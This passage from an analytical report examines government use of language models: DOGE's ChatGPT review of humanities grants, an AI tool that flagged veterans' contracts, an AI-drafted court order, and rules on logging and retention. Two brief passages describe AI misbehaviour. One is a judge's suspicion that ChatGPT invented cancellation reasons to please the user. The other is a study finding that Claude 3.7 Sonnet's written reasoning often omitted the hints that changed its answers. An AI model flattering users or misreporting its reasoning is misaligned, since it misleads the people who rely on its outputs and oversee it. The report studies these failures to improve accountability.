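The military seems to have understood the basic facts quickly. Reuters reported on March 5 that an internal inquiry had found US forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By July, an unnamed official had told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit. The administration had still not directly accepted blame, and President Trump had at first suggested that Iran might have fired the missile, although Iran has no Tomahawks.

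A general from outside Centcom led the formal investigation, which began in March, and submitted findings to Centcom in April. An official told CNN that the delay since then was due to the need to examine mistakes going back years. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays CNN's finding that, as of early July, military leaders had not ordered the full DIA review that almost always follows a notable strike. One source said the review could not run alongside the independent investigation. Others said Centcom had "locked down" the interviews, even though commanders still launching strikes could have learned from them.

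Members of Congress have tried several ways of getting answers:

- In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it.
- In June, senators sought to withhold money for Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel until the Pentagon submitted its investigation, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026).
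- In July, Democratic senators demanded the findings within a week.
- In October, more than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth about civilian casualties in Iran.

Both chambers' draft defence bills for fiscal 2027 also seek to force disclosure. The House version would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could postpone disclosure by not declaring the investigation complete, because the 30 days would not start until it did. Unnamed officials told Bloomberg in October that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon said it was still under way. By then, Hegseth's advisers had told some staff that they intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times.

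The elections have passed, and no published version appears to exist as of early December 2026. As of November 22, officials had not disclosed the causes of the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian article that draws on reporting in *The Atlantic*. The article also reports that the Pentagon had refused requests from senators of both parties to visit bases in the region. Also in November, the Republican congressman Thomas Massie introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth, arguing that Hegseth's removal of rules meant to protect civilians had led to the Minab strike.

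An Army report that surfaced in December concerns an Iranian attack that killed six US soldiers in Kuwait on March 1, not Minab, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. The Minab report may have to wait for the new Congress. IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Faces Questions Over Kuwait Strike That Killed Six US Troops* reports that Democrats have signalled they will investigate the administration's handling of the war once they control both houses next year. Committee majorities can issue subpoenas.

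## Civilian cases documented by courts and reporters

The Pentagon's report on Minab is still secret, but in three civilian cases from 2025 outsiders can reconstruct how staff used a language model. Officials testified under oath about the cancellation of humanities grants, reporters obtained the code behind a review of veterans' contracts, and a federal judge explained how his chambers released an AI-assisted draft. The public learned of these cases because somebody sued, leaked or complained, so the cases are poor evidence of how often such errors happen, but better evidence of what people could do about an error once they had seen it.

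### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and archives. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 of its grantees received letters cancelling grants worth over $100 million in total. Scholarly associations, authors and grantees sued. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Colleen McMahon, the federal judge who decided the case, used emails, spreadsheets and testimony to reconstruct what had happened.

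NEH staff had already rated the grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable" by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and similar subjects that President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. On March 12, two weeks into the president's 30-day review of contracts and grants, DOGE staff members Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before.

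Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant that NEH staff had rated "not applicable" and asked each time, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and explain factually, in less than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

Almost any museum or history book relates to inclusion in some way, and 120 characters leave room to mention one connection but not to weigh it against the rest of the project. ChatGPT answered yes to all of these:

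| Grant | ChatGPT's reason |
|---|---|
| Restoring Albany's oldest surviving Dutch colonial building | It celebrates the architecture and culture of the period |
| Digitising Boston Pops concert broadcasts from 1958 to 1979 | It shares cultural heritage |
| Publishing the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | It contributes to understanding Roman history and law |
| A history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes | The industry influenced municipal officials |
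| A documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War | The event affected Black civil rights |
| Discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences | It recognises those veterans' contributions |

ChatGPT answered no for a project in which veterans and others in West Texas would discuss war literature, because the project "focuses on veterans". McMahon compared this project with the Chinese American one and concluded that ethnicity was the only difference that mattered.

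A definition of DEI and a narrower question would probably have prevented the first four answers, but not the last two, because those matched what Fox was looking for. He testified that the Colfax film counted as DEI because "It's focused on a singular race." An agency that tested ChatGPT against Fox's judgement would have marked that answer correct, although the judge found the criterion unconstitutional.

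McMahon also suspected that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please the user. This is plausible, but she cites no test of it, and the words "relate at all" could explain much of the pattern. Rerunning the same descriptions with a neutral question would help separate the two explanations.

### The chairman who noticed

Fox copied ChatGPT's reasons into the spreadsheets he sent to NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, without telling him where they came from. McDonald noticed that some of the reasons made no sense. On April 1 he wrote that where a reason showed no DEI component, "there is no justification for canceling the project's funding". In the same email he accepted that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and Fox sent most of the letters the next day.

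McDonald's objection supports Pesch's argument that written reasons give a reviewer something to check. McDonald would have learned much less from a bare "yes" beside the Boston Pops grant. But noticing the errors did not raise the catch rate, because he could not correct any of them.

Congress gave authority over the grants to the NEH's chairperson and none to DOGE. But DOGE staff drafted the letters, typed his signature and sent them from email accounts outside the agency. McMahon called the chairperson's name on the letters "a fig leaf".

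The urgency was also partly invented. The president's 30 days ended on March 28, before DOGE sent any of the letters. On March 31, Fox told McDonald, "We're getting pressure from the top on this." Cavanaugh later testified that there was no such pressure from the White House or its budget office, and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. In the letters, DOGE told grantees that "exceptional circumstances" ruled out the usual notice. Nothing in the ruling suggests that the government would have lost anything important by spending another month reading the applications.

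How much ChatGPT affected the outcome is less clear. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared about 40. By McMahon's count, the government cancelled 1,057 as DEI-related, which leaves around 420 cancelled on other grounds, mainly, in her account, because the Biden administration had awarded them. McDonald testified that the aim was as clean a slate as possible. With 97% of the reviewed grants cancelled, most would probably have been cancelled whatever the model answered. DOGE may have used ChatGPT less to choose grants than to produce written reasons for cancellations it already wanted.

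### Why the output was the government's own

In court, the government argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to identify how a grant might relate to DEI, and Fox called the answers an "intermediary step". But neither he nor the government could name one grant for which he had disagreed with ChatGPT's reason and kept the funding. The defence would have been reasonable if he had weighed the answers and rejected some.

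McMahon refused to treat ChatGPT as a separate actor because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers. When a government adopts AI classifications in its official actions, she wrote, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". She compared the defence to that of a lawyer who files a brief full of invented cases and blames the software, an excuse courts do not accept.

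Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, considers this the ruling's key insight. He sees a language model as a tool and thinks an agency makes a mistake when it treats one as a decision-maker or a source of expertise. He adds that the exchange with ChatGPT made the discriminatory motive unusually plain, since courts can rarely read an official's question next to an answer that depends on race.

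The ruling has limited value as a precedent because it comes from a trial court, whose decisions do not bind other judges, and its point about ownership concerns constitutional claims. McMahon also found that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel NEH grants, so the cancellations would have been unlawful even if Fox had written every reason himself.

Her reasoning is hardest to apply to an agency whose staff sometimes disagree with the model. Suppose reviewers reject one recommendation in 20. The agency is still responsible for all 20 decisions, because it made them, but it could argue that its staff reached the other 19 by their own reasoning and simply agreed with the model. The rejection would support this argument by showing that somebody was reading the recommendations, but it would be weak evidence that anyone had thought about the other 19.

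### How the process came out, and what the ruling could repair

The plaintiffs' lawyers uncovered ChatGPT's role. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, and none mentioned AI. After McMahon ordered it to supplement them, it produced about 3,700 more. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, the documents describing the process were part of a motion filed on March 6, 2026 (ACLS, 2026), 11 months after the letters went out.

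The May 7 ruling declared the cancellations unlawful and without legal effect, ACLS reported, and permanently barred the government from carrying them out, according to the Free Speech Center. An earlier order in the case had suspended the cancellations and stopped the government from committing the money elsewhere. By the time of the ruling, some of the harm could not be undone. One scholar said he had lost a fellowship that depended on NEH money, and another said her grant had required her to take a year's leave from her university job.

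It is unconfirmed whether the government appealed. Ascher's July 2 article does not mention an appeal, but the usual 60-day appeal period would have run until July 6.

### The veterans' contracts

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which says it has 76,000 contracts, had to meet the same 30-day deadline with far more files. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, joined the department for DOGE on March 17, 2025, with 11 days left. By the next day he had written a program that used a language model to pick out contracts to cancel. He labelled these contracts "munchable".

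Lavingia told ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation that published its investigation in June 2025, that nobody could have done the review by hand in the time allowed. The VA had nearly 500,000 employees, so this is not certain. At 15 minutes each, 76,000 contracts would take 19,000 hours, or about 108 people working full time for the 22 working days between the order and the deadline. But the department would have had to start on the first day and take staff with the right knowledge off other work, which can also harm patients. By the time Lavingia arrived, the review would have needed more than 200 people.

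Fifteen minutes is also roughly how long a person needs to read what the model read. The program worked like this:

1. It gave the model the first few pages of a contract, or about 2,500 words.
2. The model extracted details such as the contract number and total value, and described what the supplier provided and to whom.
3. The model judged whether the contract was munchable. Lavingia had told it to spare contracts that directly supported patient care.
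4. Lavingia gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top and the others below.

The first pages of these contracts contain only a sparse summary, and the prompt did not explain how the VA works or which contracts the law requires. The model marked a core part of the VA's purchasing system as "munchable."

DOGE's AI tool for reviewing Veterans Affairs contracts also recommended cancelling internet service. ProPublica attributes this to unclear and conflicting instructions. The prompt's opening lines, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, did include an instruction to spare medical record systems and health-care computing that directly supported patients. A hospital needs an internet connection to use its electronic records, but the word "directly" makes it easy to classify that connection as outside the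 exemption.

The model's most striking error was valuing more than 1,000 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. Those contracts alone would have totaled more than $34 billion. Sorting the list by value would have exposed the error without anyone opening a contract, because the same figure appeared more than 1,000 times. The correct values were in public databases, so Lavingia didn't need a language model for this step.

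Lavingia says VA staff later corrected the values. That is believable, but it is weak evidence that they also caught the wrong labels. A wrong label on a laboratory contract looks the same as a correct one to a reader who doesn't know what the laboratory does.

Experts who examined the program for ProPublica attributed some errors to the older OpenAI models that the VA made available, which they considered unfit for complex tasks. A newer model could read more of each contract and would probably misread fewer values, but someone would still have to specify which services the department could do without.

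### What the department says its staff checked

A VA spokesman told ProPublica that department employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, review each contract several times before the VA cancels or reduces it. He said the VA would not cancel services to veterans, or work it could not do itself, without a contingency plan. Lavingia likewise said nobody had terminated a contract "without human review". He added, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

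The available numbers offer a rough test of these statements:

| Contracts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as munchable | More than 2,000 | ProPublica |
| Cancelled for any reason, by June 2025 | Nearly 600 | VA |
| Cancelled for any reason, on a later count | 655 | Democratic members of the Senate veterans' committee |
| Confirmed as both flagged and cancelled | At least 24 | ProPublica |

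The VA cancelled at most about a third of the contracts that Lavingia's model flagged, whereas DOGE cancelled nearly everything at the NEH. The difference suggests that VA staff did more than approve the list, although some flagged contracts may have been waiting for a decision. DOGE had also been choosing VA contracts to cancel before Lavingia arrived, so many of the 600 cancelled contracts may have nothing to do with his program.

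The count does not show whether staff saved the right contracts. The 24 contracts the VA ended include one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, one to analyse blood samples and one to provide tools for measuring nursing care. The VA may have had good reasons to end them, but it has not published any.

The department has not published a reliable list of the contracts it cancelled. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King said the list it shared in May was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies", according to ProPublica. ProPublica later reported that the committee's Democratic members had identified dozens more cancelled contracts than the department had listed.

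Accounts from VA employees suggest the "multiple reviews" may have been less thorough than they sound. Employees told ProPublica that in early 2025 they sometimes had little time, in one case a few hours, to justify keeping a contract that DOGE wanted to cancel. An internal email limited the justification to 255 characters, or about 40 words. These accounts describe the weeks before Lavingia wrote his program, and it is unclear whether conditions had improved by the time staff received his list. Many employees also said they could not see who made the final decisions.

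Outsiders found the errors in two stages. Lavingia published the program on his GitHub account in late March, and contractors who read it wrote to ask how to keep their contracts. They could see the criterion the program used but not its results. ProPublica then obtained the list of flagged contracts from a source and had about six specialists in AI and government purchasing examine it with the code. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, notes that officials had not disclosed how prominent a role AI played in identifying the contracts.

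### The withdrawn order in Mississippi

On July 20, 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of the federal court in Jackson, Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order blocking a state law against DEI programmes in public schools and universities. Such an order stops something for a short time until the court can consider it properly. Courts often have to issue these orders quickly because the harm the plaintiffs fear may happen in the meantime.

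Wingate's order named organisations that were not parties to the case, misquoted the state law and relied on statements attributed to people who had given none. The state's lawyers pointed out the errors within days. Wingate withdrew the order and replaced it with a corrected one that still blocked the law, so the errors may not have affected the result.

Wingate at first described the errors as clerical and did not explain their cause. In October, in a letter answering questions from Senator Chuck Grassley, he wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service built on language models, to help draft the order from public court filings. The clerk's exact prompt does not appear to be public. According to the letter, the court had mistakenly issued an early draft before his chambers did its usual checks. Wingate said he had since begun requiring a second clerk to review every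 draft and drafters to attach printed copies of the cases they cite.

If the letter is accurate, these errors got through because nobody had reviewed the draft, not because a busy reviewer missed them. The law clerks knew the case and could have checked the parties' names in a minute. The second review should therefore help, provided the chambers cannot skip it as they skipped the first.

The state's lawyers found the errors without knowing that AI had produced them, because they only had to compare the order with the law and the filings, which they already had. The cause became known only three months later, in response to a senator's questions. Until then, other courts had no reason to check their own drafts for the same problem.

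### Knowledge, time and a reason to object

In each case, somebody knew enough to recognise at least some of the errors, but the cases differed in whether that person had the time, incentive and power to stop them.

| | Humanities grants | Veterans' contracts | Mississippi order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | NEH staff, McDonald and the grantees | VA staff and the contractors | Law clerks and both sides' lawyers |
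| Time before the decision took effect | A few days for McDonald, none for grantees | Unclear, but a few hours in one earlier review | Enough for a basic check, which nobody made |
| Reason to object | Strong for grantees, mixed for McDonald | Strong for contractors and staff who relied on them | Strong for the state's lawyers |
| Power to correct | McDonald's in law, DOGE's in practice | VA officials, though staff could not see which ones | The judge |

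McDonald's incentives were mixed because he had a job to protect. In the message about pressure from the top, Fox also wrote that DOGE would prefer McDonald to "remain on our side" and asked him to say if he was "no longer interested". An official who receives such a message from people close to the president may well limit himself to one polite email. McDonald had already spotted the bad reasoning, so training him to spot it would not have helped.

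The Mississippi errors were corrected the fastest because courts send their orders to lawyers who are paid to look for errors in them, and the judge must respond to their filings. Grantees had just as much reason to object, but the letters they received did not include the reason ChatGPT generated for cancelling the grant. If the Albany foundation had received the sentence about Dutch colonial architecture two weeks before the cancellation took effect, it could have written a reply in an afternoon.

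Agencies could make this a general practice by sending people the stated reason for a decision before it takes effect and giving them time to reply. The main drawback is that nearly everyone who stands to lose money would object, including those whose grants or contracts are wasteful, and officials would have 1,400 replies to read. But the replies would come from people who know the projects, and many would point to a specific fact that an official could check in minutes.

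Advance notice would not expose errors that benefit the recipient. If Lavingia's program had labelled a useless contract as essential, the supplier would have had no reason to complain, and VA staff would have found the contract near the bottom of a long list. An agency can find such errors only by checking a sample of the cases the model recommended leaving alone.

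## Logs and what they allow others to reconstruct

The judge in the humanities grants case could compare ChatGPT's answers with the question because records of both still existed and the plaintiffs' lawyers had obtained them. Most people who challenge a decision don't have lawyers who can do this, and often there are no records to obtain. How much an outsider can work out afterwards depends on what the agency's software saved at the time and how long the agency kept it.

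### What an entry must hold

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for LLMs, found that ordinary logging is well established. Records that link a single output to the model version, prompt, retrieved documents and settings are much less common and have no agreed structure. For a government decision, the log also has to cover what the official did.

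In an invented case, a tenant facing eviction asks for an emergency rent payment, and the office must answer by 5 p.m. A language model searches her file and drafts a decision. For each field in the log, the right-hand column gives the question that nobody could answer if the office had not kept it.

| Field | Entry | Question lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Model A, version of May 3 | Which other claims might have the same fault? |
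| System instructions (given to the model in every case) | "Recommend refusal if there is no proof of an eviction date." | Did the office's own instructions tilt the result? |
| Prompt | "Draft a decision on this claim." | Did the official ask for a decision or for a refusal? |
| Documents retrieved | 6 of 31, without the landlord's letter | Did the search miss the letter, or did the model overlook it? |
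| Output | Draft refusal: "The file contains no proof of an eviction date." | Did the model or the official write the false sentence? |
| Reviewer's edits | Corrected the tenant's surname | Did the official change the reasons? |
| Time spent | 4 minutes, no documents opened | Could the official have checked the file? |
| Final decision | Refused at 4:46 p.m. by official 17 | Did anyone act on the draft, and who is responsible? |

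With all eight fields, an outsider can identify most of the faults, each of which needs a different repair. The search missed the landlord's letter, so the model's sentence was true of the six documents it received but not of the whole file. Under the office's instructions, the missing proof led to a refusal, which the official signed without opening anything.

The draft is much more important to keep than the edit record. Anyone who has the draft and the final letter can recover the edits by comparing them. Without the draft, nobody could show whether the official had typed the false sentence in the letter.

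If files can change, a document's name doesn't identify which version the model was given. A log can also store a hash of each document, which is a short code calculated from its contents. If somebody later replaces a tenant's rent statement, the new file's hash won't match the one in the log. An auditor can then tell that the model was given a different version, but she needs a saved copy to read it.

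Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that a log records how a system produced an output but does not establish that the output is correct. Even when an entry is complete, someone still has to read the 31 documents to check whether the decision was right.

### Why rerunning the prompt does not settle it

Auditors need the saved output because running the same prompt again may produce different text. An LLM assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, a fragment of a word), and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Later picks depend on earlier ones, so one different word can change the rest of the text. If each of the 300 words in a letter had a 99% chance of coming out the same, the chance of getting an identical letter would be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). An agency can often set the software to choose the most probable word every time, which removes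 most of the variation, but tiny rounding differences between runs can still change the choice when two words are almost equally probable.

The system also changes. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that developers update models, safety filters and instructions after release, and that agencies change the documents the model searches. By the time the tenant's appeal is heard, the developer may have withdrawn the May 3 version.

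Rerunning is useful for finding out how much the result depended on chance. Chaturvedi and colleagues give an example in which ten answers to one question fall into groups of seven, two and one, according to their meaning. They measure the spread with entropy:

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

If ten reruns of the tenant's case produced seven refusals, two payments and one request for more evidence, the entropy would be about 0.80. That is 73% of the maximum for three groups (ln 3 ≈ 1.10, when the groups are equal) and a sign of an unreliable answer, so the tenant could fairly argue that the draft was partly due to chance. But all ten reruns could also be refusals, since none would include the landlord's letter, and the method cannot catch an error that the model makes consistently.

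Asking the model why it recommended refusal does not help much either, because the reasons it gives may not be what produced the letter. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by slipping hints about the answer into questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but an official cannot easily tell when one has left something out.

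An auditor can test what influenced a draft by changing one input at a time. With the logged inputs and the same version of the model, she could run the tenant's case 50 times unchanged, 50 times with the landlord's letter added and 50 times with a different surname, and compare the number of refusals. This would be much better evidence than anything in the draft itself.

### How long agencies must keep logs

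Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. It lists in detail what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition: the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. It has no such list for tools that draft benefit decisions. Articles 19 and 26 require the maker and the user to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for the purposes the Act lists as high-risk. Six months could be too short for a tenant whose appeal takes eight months to reach a tribunal, although she could argue that a period shorter than the appeal does not suit the system's purpose.

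US federal agencies must document their decisions, but using a chatbot does not by itself create a federal record. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, each agency decides whether AI prompts and outputs are records, and this depends mostly on what staff do with them. The guidance dates from August 21, 2026, according to Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026). Prompts and outputs are likely to be records if staff save them in an agency system and use them for official business, but a result that nobody used is probably not a record. An agency has not necessarily "received" a conversation that is stored only on the supplier's servers.

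The tenant's draft would probably count as a record, because the official relied on it. But the guidance allows staff to destroy "intermediary" records, which are used to create a later record, once the later one exists. If the office classified the draft as intermediary, it could delete the draft as soon as the official signed the letter, unless another law or a lawsuit required keeping it. This is a serious weakness, because the draft is the only proof of who wrote the false sentence.

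Agencies can choose to keep more. The National Archives gives the example of requiring staff to save the prompts they use to search for documents the public has requested. It matters how many agencies make such choices, because more than 3.4 million people across the government were using AI in May 2026, according to an official cited in FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*.

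Security logs fill only part of the gap. In May 2026 the White House budget office told civilian agencies to keep these logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The requirements in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) cover who used a system and which data they opened, changed or destroyed. An auditor could perhaps learn from such a log that official 17 never opened the landlord's letter. The minimum list does not include prompts or outputs, so she might not learn what the model wrote.

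King County, which includes Seattle, treats prompts and results as public records whenever they relate to county business. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* advises agencies to use risk to decide which outputs, prompts, inputs and sources to keep. Records of an urgent decision to refuse rent money should rank high in any such assessment of risk.

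### Police reports without first drafts

Draft One is a tool from Axon, which sells body cameras and evidence storage to police. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses an LLM to turn the transcript into a first-person report that the officer can edit. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, identified the model as GPT-4 (ACLU, 2024). Prosecutors often decide within a few days whether to charge an arrested person, with little information other than the report.

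In July 2025 the digital rights group EFF reported that Draft One did not save its drafts. The officer copied the text into the police report, and the draft disappeared when the window closed. Nothing recorded which sentences came from the model. EFF asks what happens when a person says "yeah" to show they are listening and the model treats it as agreement or a confession. The recording would still exist, so a defence lawyer could find the error, but she could not tell whether the model or the officer had introduced it, which matters if the officer's honesty is in question.

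An Axon manager said openly that the company did not store the draft "by design", because it did not want to create more disclosure problems for police and prosecutors. Axon also pointed to its audit log. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide*, supervisors can generate a log for a user or report that shows when someone used the tool. A similar log in the tenant's case would show that official 17 had used a chatbot that afternoon, but not what the chatbot wrote.

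On October 10, 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 524, a law on police reports written with generative AI. Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* names Draft One as an example of the tools the law covers. Police must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it processed, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 524*. The report must disclose the use of AI and name the program, and the officer must sign to verify the facts.

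This is the strongest of these retention rules because it preserves the draft and links it to its source. It doesn't cover the model version, the instructions or the time the officer spent. It also protects only the first draft, even if an officer generates three and pastes in the third. An earlier version of the bill would have required police to keep every draft, according to LegiPlex. It is unconfirmed how Axon has changed Draft One for California departments, or whether it now saves drafts elsewhere.

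### An Army system that did not record its users

On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, a senior technology official in the US Army, wrote a memo about a prototype called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). The defence company Anduril was building it with Palantir, Microsoft and others to give commanders and soldiers a shared view of the battlefield. "We cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). Any authorised user could potentially open all the applications and data, whatever their clearance, and the system did not log what they did.

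The memorandum concerns security in general, and it is unconfirmed whether the prototype included a language model. But a system that does not record which user opened a file also cannot show what an officer read before acting on a model's advice. Anduril reported on September 30 that soldiers had used the prototype's software to fire 26 live artillery missions in an exercise.

Anduril replied that the memorandum was an outdated snapshot and that the normal development process had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) reports that the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, also said the Army had addressed the problems immediately. Prototypes normally have faults, and the Army's own review found these. But none of these replies explains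 what the system now records about its users.

Later accounts do not settle the point. By August 2026, the Army was scanning each application's code before admitting it, and monitoring tools had automatically quarantined one that behaved unusually, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). These measures monitor the software, which is different from recording what each person saw and did. The same month, GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) made two recommendations about NGC2, one on its schedule and one on its cost. The Army had by then chosen Anduril to lead work on the system's common data layer, still in partnership with Palantir (U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026)).

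### Objections to keeping logs

The objection that storage would cost too much is the easiest to test. A page of plain text takes up about 3 kilobytes, so 60 pages of retrieved documents would take up 180 kilobytes. A million entries of that size would fit in 180 gigabytes, less than many laptops hold. Even the 6 million pages that the military reportedly processes through Maven each day would take up about 18 gigabytes as text. The budget office had stronger grounds for objecting to storage costs when it replaced its 2021 rules on security logs, because network logs are far larger than the text of a decision. According to Vought, those rules had improved agencies' basic capabilities, but some requirements, such as keeping vast quantities of data with no clear use, were neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

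Privacy is a more serious concern. The tenant's log would contain her debts and perhaps her medical history, and a thief who broke into the system would get thousands of such files at once. Prompts can also leak through the supplier. In 2024 the National Archives barred its staff from using ChatGPT for work, partly because the service might repeat their data to other users, according to Federal News Network. An agency can reduce these risks by keeping the log on its own systems, pointing to documents it already holds instead of copying them, and deleting entries once the time for appeals has passed. It also needs a contract that gives it the log data.

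Publishing a log of military targeting could teach an enemy how to avoid being targeted, so there is good reason to keep it secret. But an inspector general or a congressional committee with security clearance can examine the log in private, so secrecy is a poor reason not to have one. Keeping the records in one place makes them more attractive to spies, so access has to be narrow and the log has to record who reads it.

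The objection that logging will drive staff to unlogged tools is harder to answer. An official who knows that a lawyer may read her prompts could use a chatbot on her own phone and type the result into the official system, where it would look like her own work. Clinicians who paste unmarked AI text into patient records create much the same problem. Some products also let users turn off the record of their chats. Nobody appears to have measured how often officials avoid logged tools, but the risk is greatest when the approved tool is slow and the deadline is close. Agencies could make the logged tool the quickest one to use and promise staff that managers will not use the logs to rank them. But that promise could make it harder to spot officials who have stopped reading the drafts, because the time they spend on each file is one of the few signs.

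## What inspectors and auditors found

An inspector general can demand records and interviews that a patient, a claimant or a reporter could get only by suing. In 2026 several US inspectors general used this power to examine how their departments manage AI. They found that many safeguards and documents were missing, but they found very little about how often a tool was wrong or how often staff noticed the errors.

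### Chatbots in veterans' hospitals

The fullest of these reviews is about language models. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lets its health staff use two general-purpose chatbots with patient information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. A clinician pastes in notes or a transcript from a visit, adds a prompt and gets a draft for the patient's record or a summary of their care.

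The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) is based on work done from October 14, 2025 to early February 2026, with a break of more than three weeks during a government shutdown. Inspectors read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes, and interviewed leaders in the health service and the technology office. Their description of their methods does not mention interviewing the doctors and nurses who used the chatbots, or comparing AI-written notes with the visits they describe. The review is therefore good evidence of what managers did and failed to do. It cannot show whether a chatbot's error harmed a patient, and the inspectors do not claim that one did.

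The best evidence of what staff did with the chatbots came from an app that two employees had built for sharing prompts. Inspectors found 135 prompts in it and classed 79 (59%) as clinical: 56 for writing notes, 17 for summarising and six for other purposes. Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) points out that staff had shared the prompts voluntarily. The 59% is therefore not the clinical share of all chatbot use, and it doesn't reflect how often each prompt was used. The department had no way of measuring how much clinical work staff did with the chatbots. But its own AI office hosted the site the app was on, so it is hard to argue that clinical use was a surprise.

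The department did not centrally check or test the shared prompts. To show why this matters, the inspectors cited a 2025 study by Asgari and others of AI-written clinical notes. The study found invented content at a rate of 1.5%, and 44% of the inventions were major, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The notes also left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major.

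Multiplying the last two figures gives about six major omissions per 1,000 relevant sentences (0.035 × 0.17 ≈ 0.006). At that rate, a doctor who saw 15 patients a day, with 40 relevant sentences per visit, would have to spot three or four major omissions a day between appointments. The department's own rates could be higher or lower, since they depend on the model and the wording of the prompt.

### The search engine comparison

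The department did not label either chatbot high-impact, so the testing and monitoring duties for high-impact AI did not apply. It had given that label and its safeguards to Ambient AI Scribe, a tool on trial that listens to a visit and drafts the note. A doctor who pastes a transcript into Copilot Chat and asks for a note gets much the same help without those safeguards.

In interviews, the department's AI leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and stressed that each user is responsible for the result. The inspectors called the comparison flawed because a search engine finds links, while a chatbot turns its sources into new text. They are right, and the difference matters most for review, because a doctor who receives a finished note, unlike one who follows a link, can use it without reading the source. The next doctor to open the patient's record may see only the note.

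The department could have made the stronger argument that the AI is not a principal basis for anything, because a doctor chooses the treatment and the note only records the visit. But that argument would apply equally to the scribe, which the department had already accepted as high-impact.

The inspectors made a similar argument about their own use of Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and documents for this inspection. They wrote that this use was not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions. They had colleagues review their prompts and then compared the output with the source material. This would catch an invented statement but might not catch an interview passage that Copilot had left out. The weakness is small, since people can verify the inspection's main findings from the documents, but it shows how natural it is for any office to classify its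 own use of AI as not high-impact.

One AI leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The inspectors accepted that this fits M-25-21, which directs agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucratic requirements, but the memorandum also directs them to manage each risk in proportion to its size. Officials who want to introduce a tool quickly can follow the first instruction and leave risk management to each doctor.

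### Notes that nobody can trace

The department's staff report medical errors and near misses in a shared system that receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

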